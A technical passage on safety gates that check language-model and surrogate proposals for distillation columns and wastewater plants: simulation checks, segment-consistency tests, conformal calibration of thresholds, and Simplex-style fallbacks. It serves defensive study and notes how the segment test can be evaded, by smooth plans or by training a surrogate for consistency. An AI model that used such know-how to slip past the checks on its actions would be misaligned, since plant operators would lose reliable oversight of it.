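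Rosenthal sorts the 590 blocks by their effect. In 318 cases the gate replaced an off-specification proposal with the specification, which helped. In 221 cases it replaced the specification with itself, which changed nothing. The remaining 51 blocks ended the run because the gate had no accepted target to substitute. The 318 useful blocks are not strong evidence for the gate. Only 56 of all the blocks came from any limit other than the 99% one, so at least 262 of the useful blocks must have come from the conflict between the specification and that limit. In those situations, the gate would probably have blocked a good proposal too. It improved control because the target it was holding happened to be the right one.

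The obvious repair is to separate the target from the limit. The largest overshoot was about 0.0006, so a target of 98.9% under a limit of 99% would have left enough room, though the product would have been slightly less pure. Where the limit doesn't protect anyone from harm, it could be moved instead. Rosenthal ranks separating the target from the limit first, followed by a more lenient rule for brief overshoots at the first proposal and a substitute that can steer the column back to specification. The study tested none of these three repairs.

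### A detection rate of 100%

The gate checked 1,839 proposals and had a detection rate of 100%. Rosenthal warns against reading this as a success, because the study defined a proposal as unsafe if the gate's own simulation broke a limit. Recomputing the verdicts from the recorded margins shows that the software applied its rule consistently. It cannot reveal unsafe proposals that the simulation missed, such as the early steps of the drift, which passed the gate and led to trouble later.

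A detection rate is informative only if proposals are judged independently of the gate. On a real column, accepted proposals could be judged by the purity measured over the next half hour. Refused proposals are harder to judge because nobody carries them out. A second simulator, built separately, could be used to judge those, although it would have its own errors.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

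Rosenthal's gate checks whether a proposed action would break a limit. This check is of little use when the plant is already in trouble and may break a limit whatever anyone does. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) study that situation in a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. They inject 20 combinations of faults, such as failed pumps, leaks and biased sensors. Without intervention, 18 of the 20 combinations stop the plant.

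The simulation check runs each proposal and a "no action" case for 30 minutes on a copy of the plant. It accepts a proposal that restores normal operation. If none does, it ranks the options first by whether they avoid a shutdown, then by how long they delay one, and then by how few problems they leave unresolved. It carries out the best proposal only if the forecast is better than for doing nothing.

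In one fault, the drum that holds the column's reflux was leaking. A language model without the simulation check lowered the drum's level target, which drew out more liquid, and the plant stopped at about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes if nobody had intervened. With the check, the chosen plan cut the feed and reduced the demand for reflux, and the drum had enough liquid to last until the leak ended.

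Another version combines simulation with written rules. The rules require evidence, authority and the correct procedure for each action. The simulation then scores the plant's distance from each limit, from 1 at normal operation to 0 at the limit. The gate rejects a proposal that crosses a limit or lowers the smallest score by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. For example, a reactor might normally run at 3.0 bar and have a limit of 4.0 bar. If the pressure would peak at 3.6 bar without action and at 3.9 bar under the proposal, the scores are 0.4 and 0.1. The gate rejects the proposal because the score drops by 0.3, even though 3.9 bar is within the limit.

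The results across language models are much less clear than the single example. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios:

| Language model | No check | Review by the same language model | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
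| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the first row, the language model could intervene every five minutes while a fault lasted, and checking its actions in simulation cut the stops from nine to five. In the other rows, it acted only when a new alarm or failure required a decision, and simulation made almost no difference. This may be because a model that intervenes often has more chances to do harm, so the check can prevent more. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. The versions also differ in how they plan actions and respond to a refusal, so it is hard to attribute the results to the check alone.

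Still, adding simulation to the rules led to more stops in three of the five rows. If the increase isn't chance, needless refusals may partly explain it. When a pump has failed, refusing every proposal leaves the plant heading for a shutdown, so a strict gate isn't necessarily a cautious one. In four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling, none of the permitted actions tested kept the plant within its limits on its own.

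A refused proposal can guide the next one. *OperAItor* lets the language model make up to four proposals for each decision. In the repeated-decision runs, the first proposal was accepted in only 3% of the simulation-checked decisions. Vyas and colleagues recommend that a refusal include the limit breached, the size of the breach and the equipment involved, because each new simulation takes time. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the feedback may include a request for a slower ramp or a pause between steps.

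When decisions were repeated, each took an average of 21 seconds without a check and 167 seconds with simulation. The study paused the simulated plant while the computer was working. In one scenario the plant stops about seven minutes after a pump fails, so on a real plant the check would have used up a large part of the available time.

### When the simulator is not the plant

In both studies, the gate's simulator was an exact copy of the simulated plant, so the tests left out the largest source of error in a real installation, the mismatch between simulator and plant. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) states that such methods work only as well as the simulation represents the physical process.

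Copying a real column's state into the simulator is itself difficult. Rosenthal's gate reads all 82 state variables directly from the plant's simulator. A real column has a limited number of sensors, and engineers have to estimate the rest, so a drifting thermometer can start the simulation in the wrong state. An engineer can allow for known errors by tightening the limits. If the simulator's purity forecasts can be wrong by 0.5 percentage points, a gate protecting a lower limit of 97% should refuse any action with a forecast below 97.5%. Tightening both limits by that amount would halve the width of Column A's 97% to 99% band.

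The forecast also requires an assumption about the future feed. Rosenthal's gate holds the feed constant, although the test scenarios change it five minutes into each run, so the first simulation never includes the change. A longer horizon can reveal harm that develops slowly, but it depends more on such assumptions. In one *OperAItor* scenario, repeated adjustments by an unchecked language model led to a plant stop at about 237 minutes. A 30-minute forecast of the first adjustments would have ended hours before the stop.

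Vyas and colleagues suggest that the gate continue to monitor actions that take effect slowly, comparing the plant's measured behavior with the forecast after it accepts them. A growing gap can reveal a poor simulator or an unexpected disturbance while there is still time to intervene. The comparison also gives the engineer a record of the simulator's errors on the real plant, which neither benchmark study could provide.

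### Running the surrogate's forecast in segments

The Aalborg wastewater study introduces a test for plants that have only a learned surrogate. The surrogate first forecasts the whole run at once. The gate then splits the run into segments, and the surrogate forecasts them in order, starting each from the predicted end of the previous one. An exact model would give the same forecast with or without the splits. If one forecast stays within the limit and another crosses it, the surrogate must be wrong somewhere, and the gate refuses the action.

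Let π stand for a way of cutting the run, τ for the limit and ŷ_t(π) for the forecast at time t. The margin for each version is

$$m(\pi)=\tau-\max_t \hat y_t(\pi)$$

and the versions disagree about safety if

$$\min_{\pi} m(\pi)<0\le \max_{\pi} m(\pi)$$

The study places the cuts where the planned controls or the forecast disturbances change most. Let v_t be the list of those values at time t. The size of each change is

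$$\Delta_t=\left\lVert\frac{v_{t+1}-v_t}{\hat s}\right\rVert$$

where ŝ contains each variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of its usual spread. The gate picks the three times with the largest changes and builds versions with one, two and three cuts. Together with the uncut forecast, this makes four forecasts for each action. An engineer who implements the formula will run into a practical snag. A setpoint that keeps one value for more than half of the run has a median absolute deviation of zero, so the divisor needs a minimum value.

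The low-oxygen setting from the first section is an example of this test. The limit on nitrous oxide was 0.0465, and the uncut forecast peaked at 0.0426, a margin of 0.0039. The largest planned change was to aeration, at step 6 of the 16-step run. With a cut at that point, the forecast peaked at 0.0549, a margin of −0.0084. The two margins had opposite signs, so the gate refused the setting. The refusal was right because the peak in BSM2 was 0.0599, above the limit, although even the cut forecast was 0.005 too low.

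The Aalborg team doesn't establish why the cut made such a difference. One possible explanation is that a forecast of the whole run smooths over an abrupt change, while a new segment makes the surrogate start again from the conditions at that moment. The cut also helps the operator because it marks a recognisable event. The gate can report that the approval failed at the aeration step, which is more useful than an unexplained uncertainty score.

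### How many false approvals the test catches

The Aalborg team tried the test on low-oxygen settings in BSM2, with 16 random seeds. The uncut forecast approved 840 cases, of which BSM2 marked 187 as unsafe and 653 as safe. The team compared several ways of choosing the cuts:

| Cuts | Unsafe approvals caught (of 187) | Safe approvals blocked (of 653) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One at the midpoint | 20 | 9 |
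| Random places | 19 | 6 |
| Largest changes in controls or disturbances | 93 | 16 |
| Places chosen by search to strain the margin most | 130 | 20 |

Cutting at the largest changes caught half of the unsafe approvals (95% confidence interval 42% to 57%) and blocked 2.4% of the safe ones. Random cuts with the same number of forecasts caught only a tenth of the unsafe approvals, so the gain came from where the cuts were made. The interval probably understates the uncertainty somewhat, because cases that share a scenario or a trained model are not fully independent.

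The simulation test caught half of the unsafe approvals. Before the test, 187 of the 840 approved actions (22%) would have broken the nitrous oxide limit. Of the 731 that passed, 94 (13%) still would have. The settings were deliberately risky, so the share would be lower in ordinary operation, but passing the test does not certify that an action is safe.

The errors also clustered where the savings were largest. Among 27 low-oxygen scenarios, 17 were unsafe, and the uncut forecast approved 15 of those. The safe scenarios had a median saving of 2.4% in aeration energy, while savings among the unsafe ones reached 7.0%, so an optimiser that minimises energy use would favour the unsafe settings.

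The search-based cuts caught 37 more unsafe approvals than the cuts at large changes and blocked only four more safe ones. The Aalborg team treats the search-based cuts as an upper bound on what the test can detect. They need more computing, but they seem the better choice for a plant that makes a decision every few hours.

With a horizon of 24 steps instead of 16, the standard test, which cuts at the largest changes, caught none of 194 unsafe approvals, and the search caught 48. The paper gives no firm explanation. An engineer should verify the catch rate at the exact horizon the plant will use, because a good result at 16 steps is evidently weak evidence of a good result at 24.

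The Aalborg team also tried requiring an action to pass both the test and the support check. In the three groups of BSM2 scenarios where the support check alone had always led to an unsafe choice, using both led to none over 12 steps, but a third of the choices were unsafe at 16 steps. On recorded plant data, adding the test to the support check lowered the share of unsafe acceptances from 26.6% to 4.7% at Avedøre and from 8.3% to zero at Agtrup. All of this evidence comes from wastewater treatment. In exploratory trials on batch processes, the surrogate's forecasts diverged, so there are no results for the test there.

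### Why agreement does not show that the surrogate is right

Disagreement between the forecasts proves that the surrogate has an error, but agreement proves very little, because a wrong model can be perfectly consistent. Suppose a pollutant decays by 10% per step, but the surrogate has learned a decay of 20%. Starting from 1, the surrogate forecasts 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107 after ten steps. Splitting the forecast into segments of six and four steps gives 0.8⁶ × 0.8⁴, which is also 0.107. The true value is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. If the concentration had to be below 0.2 by then, every version of the forecast would wrongly show that the action meets the limit.

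The test could miss the Avedøre surrogate's doubtful link between air and ammonium in this way, because the surrogate would apply the same link in every segment. The forecasts, like those of an ensemble trained on one set of records, contain no independent information that could expose the mistake.

Training can make agreement even weaker evidence. The segment test's surrogate builds on an earlier model by Simethy and colleagues, whose training encouraged forecasts over a long interval to match those made in shorter pieces. This is a reasonable way to keep long forecasts stable when sensors report at irregular times. However, it also teaches the surrogate to pass a consistency test, even if its forecasts of the plant become no more accurate. Giving consistency more weight in training could therefore reduce refusals without improving safety.

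The choice of actions can also weaken the test. The Aalborg team notes that someone could evade it by planning controls without large changes at the moments that matter. An optimiser could have the same effect, because the usual penalty on large control moves makes its plans smooth. The three largest changes in a smooth plan may be no more informative than random points, and cutting at random points caught only 19 of the 187 unsafe approvals. A plant that uses such an optimiser should measure the test's catch rate on the optimiser's own plans, with outcomes from a mechanistic simulator or the plant itself.

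## Setting the threshold from calibration data

A gate needs a threshold to turn the support score, or the margin between a forecast and a limit, into a decision. An engineer who picks the threshold by eye cannot state how often the gate will be wrong. Conformal methods compute the threshold from a calibration set and attach an error rate to it. That rate can refer to needless refusals or to unsafe acceptances, and confusing the two is probably the most serious mistake at this step.

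### The split conformal quantile

Suppose the calibration set holds n scores and a new score arrives. If all n + 1 scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest. Ignoring ties, its chance of being no larger than the kth smallest calibration score is k/(n + 1). To pass at least a share 1 − α of new cases, the engineer therefore sets the threshold at

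$$\hat q=s_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where s₍ₖ₎ is the kth smallest score and the brackets mean rounding up. The argument works for any score and any surrogate, good or bad.

Avedøre has 64 calibration windows. For a refusal rate of 10%, 65 × 0.9 = 58.5, which rounds up to 59, so the threshold is the 59th smallest score and the expected pass rate is 59/65, or 90.8%. The 58th score would give 89.2%, just short of the 90% target. For a refusal rate of 1%, 65 × 0.99 = 64.35, which rounds up to 65, but there are only 64 scores. A 1% refusal rate requires at least 99 windows.

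The 90.8% is an average over all the calibration sets the plant might have produced, and the engineer has only one of them. For a single set, the true pass rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, here 59 and 6. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from about 83% to 96%. With 64 windows, the gate may therefore refuse anywhere from about 4% to 17% of normal operation. With 640 windows, the range for the pass rate would narrow to about 88% to 92%.

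The Aalborg score takes its ten nearest neighbours from the same 64 windows that set the threshold. If the software counts a calibration window as its own neighbour, one of that window's ten distances is zero, which lowers its score by roughly a tenth. A new window's score is not lowered in this way, so it would fail more often than the formula predicts. Leaving each window out of its own neighbour set removes most of the problem.

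### A limit on refusals, not on unsafe actions

Setting the threshold at a quantile of the support score limits how often the gate refuses operation that resembles the calibration set, but not how often it accepts an unsafe action. The calculation doesn't use the outcomes of actions, so the threshold would be the same even if every action in the calibration set had broken the nitrous oxide limit.

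Simethy and colleagues call their 10% a "target risk" and cite conformal risk control for it, which is easy to misread. A threshold set this way gave the support check an unsafe acceptance rate of 26.6% at Avedøre.

Controlling unsafe acceptances requires labels that record whether each action in the calibration set broke a limit. Plant archives can supply labels for actions that operators took. Labels for untried actions have to come from a mechanistic simulator, and any guarantee is then relative to the simulator's labels, including the incorrect ones.

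### Conformal risk control

Once there are labels, the engineer can control a loss directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the quantile argument to any loss with a known maximum B. Let λ be the strictness of the gate and R̂ₙ(λ) the average loss on the n calibration cases at that strictness. The method chooses the least strict setting that satisfies

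$$\hat\lambda=\inf\left\{\lambda:\ \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha\right\}$$

The second term assigns the new case the largest possible loss. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case is then at most α. The split conformal quantile is the special case in which the loss is 1 when a score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

For a gate, the loss can be 1 when the gate accepts an action that breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. With 64 labelled cases and α = 10%, the number of accepted unsafe actions plus one must not exceed 6.5, so the engineer can loosen the threshold as long as the gate accepts no more than five unsafe actions. For α = 5% the allowance is two. For α = 1% no threshold qualifies, and the gate has to refuse every action. The loss can also be graded, for instance by how far the nitrous oxide peak exceeds the limit, provided the excess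 has a known maximum.

The method needs a monotone loss, meaning that a stricter gate never increases the loss on any case. The proof compares the chosen threshold with the one the engineer would have picked if they had known the new outcome. The chosen threshold is at least as strict, so its loss is no higher. Without monotonicity this step fails, and Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B for any α. The loss in the previous paragraph is monotone because tightening a gate can only remove acceptances.

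### Joint and conditional risk

Suppose operators submit 1,000 proposals, the gate accepts 100, and 30 of those 100 are unsafe. The chance that a proposal is both accepted and unsafe is 3%, but the chance that an accepted proposal is unsafe is 30%. A certificate limiting the first probability to 5% would be correct, but an operator who thought it meant that at most 5% of accepted proposals are unsafe would greatly underestimate the risk.

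Let A = 1 when the gate accepts an action and L = 1 when the action is unsafe, with each 0 otherwise. The joint risk is then E[AL], and the conditional risk is E[AL]/E[A]. Conformal risk control with the loss above limits the joint risk, which a gate can keep low by accepting very few actions.

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend controlling the joint risk when total harm has a fixed limit, and the conditional risk when only low-risk cases may be accepted. A wastewater plant with a yearly emissions allowance has a fixed limit on total harm. If its gate decides once an hour, a joint risk of 1% permits about 88 unsafe acceptances a year on average. The person deciding whether to follow an approval needs the conditional risk.

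Conditional risk is harder to control because tightening the gate can raise it. If 2 of 20 accepted actions are unsafe, the risk is 10%. A stricter threshold that happens to refuse ten of the safe ones leaves 2 in 10, or 20%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that a guarantee is still possible if the threshold is stable, meaning that it hardly moves when one calibration case is left out. Let K be the largest number of places in the ranking by which it moves. The joint loss can then exceed its target by up to

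$$\beta=\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}$$

To convert this to an excess in the conditional risk, the engineer has to divide β by the share of cases accepted, which the paper's final formula omits. With 64 cases, α = 10%, an average K of 1 and half the cases accepted, the bound on the conditional risk is 15.5%. K stays small when the score ranks safe actions well above unsafe ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds an excess of order √(log m/n) when choosing among m candidate thresholds, so halving the excess takes about four times as many calibration cases.

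### Selective conformal risk control

Another approach, from *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025), controls the risk among accepted cases in two stages. The first sets a confidence threshold so that the system answers at least a required share of cases. The second applies conformal risk control only to the accepted cases. In the paper's image tests, the second stage sets how many possible labels each answer includes. In a plant, it could set the margin added to a forecast peak. This use is suitable because widening the margin never makes the true peak more likely to exceed the forecast plus the margin.

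Choosing cases with a threshold computed from the calibration set treats those cases differently from the new one, which breaks exchangeability. The first variant of the method avoids this by including the new case's score in the first-stage calculation and repeating the calculation for every new case. If it accepts m calibration cases, their losses may then total at most (m + 1)α − 1. The paper's printed formula rounds (m + 1)α up to a whole number, which is too lenient. With 20 accepted cases and α = 10%, it allows two failures, and the risk could reach 3/21, or 14.3%. The unrounded rule allows one failure, for a risk of at most 2/21, or 9.5%.

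The second variant computes its thresholds once and reuses them, with an allowance for sampling error. The two performed almost identically on photographs and retinal scans, but the photographs came with a calibration set of about 10,000. The allowance is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where δ is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. For 64 windows and δ = 10% it comes to 0.17, more than the whole risk budget of 0.10, so the gate would refuse everything. With 400 candidate pairs of thresholds and 70% of cases accepted, the plant would need about 1,100 labelled cases even if none of them failed.

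In a plant, neither variant's guarantee carries over to the actions the gate finally allows. After the second stage, the gate still has to reject actions whose forecast plus margin exceeds the limit, and the guarantee doesn't account for this further selection.

### Exact binomial bounds

The simplest way to bound the failure rate of accepted actions is to count failures. If the engineer fixes the threshold first and then collects k independent accepted actions, none of which breaks a limit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). With 15 accepted actions and no failures, the bound is still 18%.

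The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this calculation to samples with failures. It is the largest failure rate at which so few failures would still have a 5% chance of occurring. The table gives the number of accepted actions needed to reach a bound with 95% confidence:

| Bound on failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
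| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Only accepted proposals count towards these totals, so establishing a 1% bound for a gate that accepts half of all proposals takes about 600 labelled cases, even with no errors among the accepted ones. In return, the bound applies to the accepted actions themselves and holds for 95% of calibration sets, whereas conformal risk control limits only the average risk over calibration sets.

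The bound holds for one threshold fixed in advance. Engineers more often try many thresholds and keep the loosest one whose error rate on the calibration set looks acceptable. This favours thresholds whose calibration error rate is low by chance. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) measured how often thresholds chosen this way exceed the error budget. With 200 simulated calibration cases and a 5% budget for errors among accepted cases, they exceeded it in 49% to 73% of trials. In a task of detecting abnormal sounds in recordings of industrial machines, they exceeded it in up to 68% of the random splits.

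Dividing δ by the number of thresholds tried restores the guarantee. With 200 candidates and δ = 10%, this raises the number of clean acceptances needed for a 10% bound from 22 to 73. Zhou and Wang saw no overruns in the simulated trials with this correction. But at the 5% budget the corrected rule accepted fewer than 1% of cases, and on the machine recordings it refused nearly every case at budgets up to 20%, because the detectors were weak.

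### Routing between a surrogate and a slower model

In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) use exact bounds to decide when a fast surrogate may replace an accurate but slow model. Their gate uses only the inputs and runs before either model. They count a case as unsafe if the surrogate's absolute error exceeds the slow model's by more than a chosen tolerance. They tested the gate on 35 datasets that record how the settings of machine-learning models affect accuracy, with about 300 calibration cases in each.

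The gate should have exceeded its budget in at most 10% of tests, but it did so in 12% when the budget was 20%, 21% when it was 10%, and 36% when it was 5%. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to strict budgets, under which the gate accepts few cases and most of the tests that count are borderline. The search procedure is another likely cause. It starts at the loosest threshold and tries stricter ones until one passes, without correcting for the repeated attempts. Uddin and colleagues justify this by fixed-sequence testing, but that method has to stop at the first failure. Some overruns may also be noise, since the test sets were as small as the calibration sets.

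Fixed-sequence testing lets an engineer test several thresholds without correcting for multiple tests. The engineer fixes the order of the thresholds beforehand, starting with a strict one that still accepts enough cases for the bound to be attainable. The engineer then loosens the threshold one step at a time, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

Uddin and colleagues also tested a more obvious design, which predicts the surrogate's extra error and adds a split conformal margin. It exceeded a 20% budget in 56% of the tests, and in 72% with a more flexible regression model. The margin is valid over all cases, but the gate uses the surrogate only where the predicted error is low, and in a disproportionate share of those cases the prediction is too optimistic. They conclude that predicting safe or unsafe directly is more reliable.

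Their feasibility condition is useful before anyone collects calibration data. If a share π of the proposals is safe, a conditional risk of at most α requires

$$\frac{\text{share of safe actions accepted}}{\text{share of unsafe actions accepted}}\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}{\pi\,\alpha}$$

In the Aalborg low-oxygen trials, 78% of the 840 actions that the uncut forecast approved were safe. To reach a conditional risk of 5%, a test would have to accept safe actions at 5.4 times the rate of unsafe ones. The segment test accepted 97.5% of the safe actions and 50.3% of the unsafe ones, a ratio of 1.9. A larger calibration set would measure that shortfall more precisely, but reducing it requires a score that better separates safe actions from unsafe ones.

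### Autocorrelated data

Every guarantee so far assumes exchangeable or independent cases, and plant data are neither. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why the split conformal quantile often works tolerably anyway. For a plant whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, and a score that uses only the current window, the average pass rate falls short of its target by at most

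$$\min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau}{n+1}+2\beta(\tau)\right\}$$

where β(τ) measures how much dependence remains across a gap of τ windows. If the dependence is gone after six windows, a set of 64 can lose up to 6/65, or 9 percentage points, so a 90% pass rate could drop to 81%. With 640 windows the loss is below one point. A score that also reads earlier windows loses somewhat more. It helps to leave a gap between the training and calibration periods, because a surrogate may fit the hours just after its training data unusually well.

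That result concerns the average. The pass rate in any particular week can stray much further, as Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, show. For n calibration windows and m later ones, the standard error of the realised pass rate is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac1m}$$

For independent windows σ² is α(1 − α), so with 64 of each and α = 10% the standard error is 5.3 points. If the pass-or-refuse results of neighbouring windows have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, the variance triples and the standard error grows to 9.2 points. A week with a 75% pass rate would then not be strong evidence that anything was wrong with the gate. Zhai and colleagues estimate σ by cutting the calibration record into blocks and measuring how much the block averages vary. Their simplest formula fails if dependence fades extremely slowly, as it may in a plant with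 large tanks.

Blocking is also a natural way to reduce dependence between the samples in a binomial count. Three hundred acceptances from consecutive minutes cover only five hours of operation and are probably strongly correlated. Counting one acceptance per day brings the samples much closer to independence, but a 1% bound then requires ten months of error-free days. Simulated data can have the same problem. In the segment-test trials, Simethy and colleagues calibrated on 96 windows per random seed, but these came from only eight episodes. Blocking still assumes that separate blocks are nearly independent and that the plant behaves similarly in all of them. For a claim about a whole controller, each block should be a complete run.

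### Drift and new operating modes

A certificate applies to the mix of conditions in its calibration set. Zhou and Wang showed this by calibrating on some groups of simulated cases and testing on others. With random splits of the same data, the rule based on the exact bound exceeded its budget in at most 1% of trials. On unseen groups, it did so in 11% to 30%. For the machine recordings, nearly all the overruns involved one machine type, valves. At a 40% budget, the rule overran in 63% of the trials that had valves in the test set and in none of the others. A column's gate is in a similar position when the column starts making a new product.

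Zhou and Wang also tried setting a separate threshold for each known group and using the strictest of them. That nearly eliminated the overruns at a 10% budget, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%, and the rule still has no guarantee for uncalibrated groups.

A less drastic repair is to weight each calibration case by how common its conditions are now, divided by how common they were in the calibration set. Suppose 8 of 64 windows come from winter, and winter conditions now make up half of operation. Each winter window gets a weight of 4 and each of the others 0.57. The weighted set is then only about as informative as 28 equally weighted windows. The method assumes that the engineer knows these ratios and that the same action under the same conditions still has the same effect. It can correct for a colder season if the calibration set includes some winter windows, but not for a fouled heat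 exchanger that changes the column's response.

Online updating does not assume that the future resembles the past. Gibbs and Candès's method, which Barber and Pananjady class as an adaptation for time series, adjusts the threshold after each outcome. With a 10% target error rate, each error tightens the threshold by nine small steps and each correct decision loosens it by one. The long-run error rate approaches 10% even if the plant drifts, although the rate in a given week can be much higher.

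This is acceptable for needless refusals but doubtful for unsafe acceptances. A long run of safe decisions keeps loosening the threshold until an unsafe action gets through, so the method needs occasional failures to work. A fixed upper limit on how far the threshold may loosen would limit this, but the long-run guarantee would no longer hold. The updates also depend on learning outcomes promptly, and a nitrous oxide peak may arrive hours after the decision.

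### Reusing the calibration set

Calibration data lose their value once they influence the design. If an engineer tries several support scores on the 64 windows and keeps the best, those windows have become training data. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) requires three separate sets for this reason. The engineer trains the model and the score on the first, fixes the candidate thresholds and the targets on the second, and uses the third only once, to certify. The certificate bounds the conditional risk, the acceptance rate and the net benefit together, so a gate that refuses nearly everything cannot pass. If no candidate meets the targets, the procedure reports that none is feasible.

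Checking a bound every week and stopping as soon as it passes is also a search, so it requires guarantees that are valid at every moment. These guarantees become important when the gate reopens.

### Feedback from the gate's own actions

Once the gate is live, it changes the data available for recalibrating it. Outcomes are observed only for accepted actions, so calibration data collected during operation contain no evidence about actions just beyond the threshold. The fallback controller also steers the plant into different states from those in the old archive. If an optimiser learns which proposals pass, its proposals cluster where the gate is most lenient. Weighting the data can correct for some of this if the engineer knows how likely each controller was to choose each action, and if the old controller sometimes chose the actions that the new one tends to choose.

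A more cautious fix is to change the controller gradually. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) blends a safe policy with a more aggressive one and searches upwards from the safest setting, the opposite direction from standard conformal risk control. Its guarantee for non-monotone losses depends on the loss changing smoothly with the setting and on the chosen setting staying stable when one calibration case changes. On a column, the engineer could widen the permitted purity targets by a small step, collect labelled outcomes under the new setting, and recalibrate before the next step. Each step needs its own calibration data, and at one independent case a day, even a 5% bound takes 59 days without a failure.

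## What runs the plant when the check fails

Whatever takes over after a refusal, whether a simple controller, a person or a shutdown sequence, must be able to keep the plant within its limits from the state the plant is in at that moment. The engineer therefore has to choose the fallback before setting the point of refusal, because a slower fallback has to take over earlier.

### The latest moment to refuse

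*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial written mainly for aerospace, distinguishes allowed states from safe ones. A state is allowed if the system is within its limits now, and safe if the backup controller can also keep it within them from then on. A car moving at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit the wall, but the state isn't safe because braking can no longer prevent the crash.

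A filling tank shows how to calculate the boundary. Suppose the level must stay below 300 cm and is rising by 1 cm per second. The gate checks the level every 10 seconds and needs 5 seconds to compute and send its decision. The inlet valve takes 40 seconds to close, and the level sensor can read up to 5 cm too low. The level may pass the threshold just after a check, so the full 10 seconds count. The gate must hand over at

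$$h_{\text{switch}}=h_{\max}-r\,(t_{\text{check}}+t_{\text{compute}}+t_{\text{valve}})-e=300-1\times(10+5+40)-5=240\ \text{cm}$$

This cautiously assumes that the valve passes its full flow until the moment it shuts. Under the same assumption, a level of 270 cm is allowed but no longer safe.

The rate r has to be the fastest rise the learned model could cause before the fallback takes effect. If the model can double the inflow, r is 2 cm per second and the threshold drops to 185 cm. Limiting how far the model can move the valve in one step would reverse much of that drop.

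The choice of fallback matters even more. If an operator needs five minutes to notice the alarm and respond, the level rises a further 3 metres in that time, so even starting with an empty tank would not leave enough room. If the level rose by only 0.1 cm per second, the operator could take over at about 260 cm.

### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
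| Hold the last accepted setpoint | Short refusals on a process that settles by itself | The setpoint may not fit the new conditions |
| Return to a fixed safe setpoint | Plants with one well-tested operating point | The move can cause an upset, and one point rarely suits every feed |
| PID control | Loops that barely affect each other, well inside their limits | It reacts to errors and does not look ahead to limits |
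| Robust MPC | Coupled processes that run close to their limits | It needs a sound model and a true bound on disturbances |
| Operator | Slow processes and decisions that need judgement | Slow and sometimes mistaken responses |
| Shutdown | States from which no controller can keep the limits | Lost production, and the hazards of stopping and restarting |

Holding the last setpoint is the easiest option to program, but it would be useless in the tank, where the level keeps rising if the last accepted setpoint was an open inlet valve. On Rosenthal's distillation column, the held target had sometimes already drifted away from the specification. A hold therefore needs a time limit. A sensible sequence might be to hold for a few minutes, ramp to a fixed safe setpoint and then ask an operator what to do. Each stage has to be able to recover the plant from whatever state the previous one leaves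 it in.

The choice of fallback also depends on why the gate refused. If the level sensor looked faulty, a PID loop that reads the same sensor is no more reliable. The fallback then needs a second sensor or a fixed valve position that is safe without a level reading. If a pump has failed or an exchanger has fouled, the fallback may no longer suit the plant. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change a system's dynamics so much that a backup controller designed for the healthy system no longer works.

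A shutdown has to meet the same condition as the other options. A reactor that produces heat still needs cooling after its feed stops, so the gate must trigger the shutdown while enough cooling remains to complete it. The independent trip stays in place as a backup to all of these fallbacks.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is the standard design for switching between a trusted and an untrusted controller. Its inventors meant it to let factories try new software without having to trust it. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that proved a better process on a pilot plant. The line manager wouldn't install it because the last change to the control code had brought the whole process down.

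The Simplex architecture has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but may contain errors, a simple safety controller, and decision logic that chooses between them. Sha and colleagues divide the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (which involve damage or injury), and hazardous states in between. The safety controller takes over when the complex controller moves the plant out of the operational states. The safety margin is the distance from that point to the nearest mishap state.

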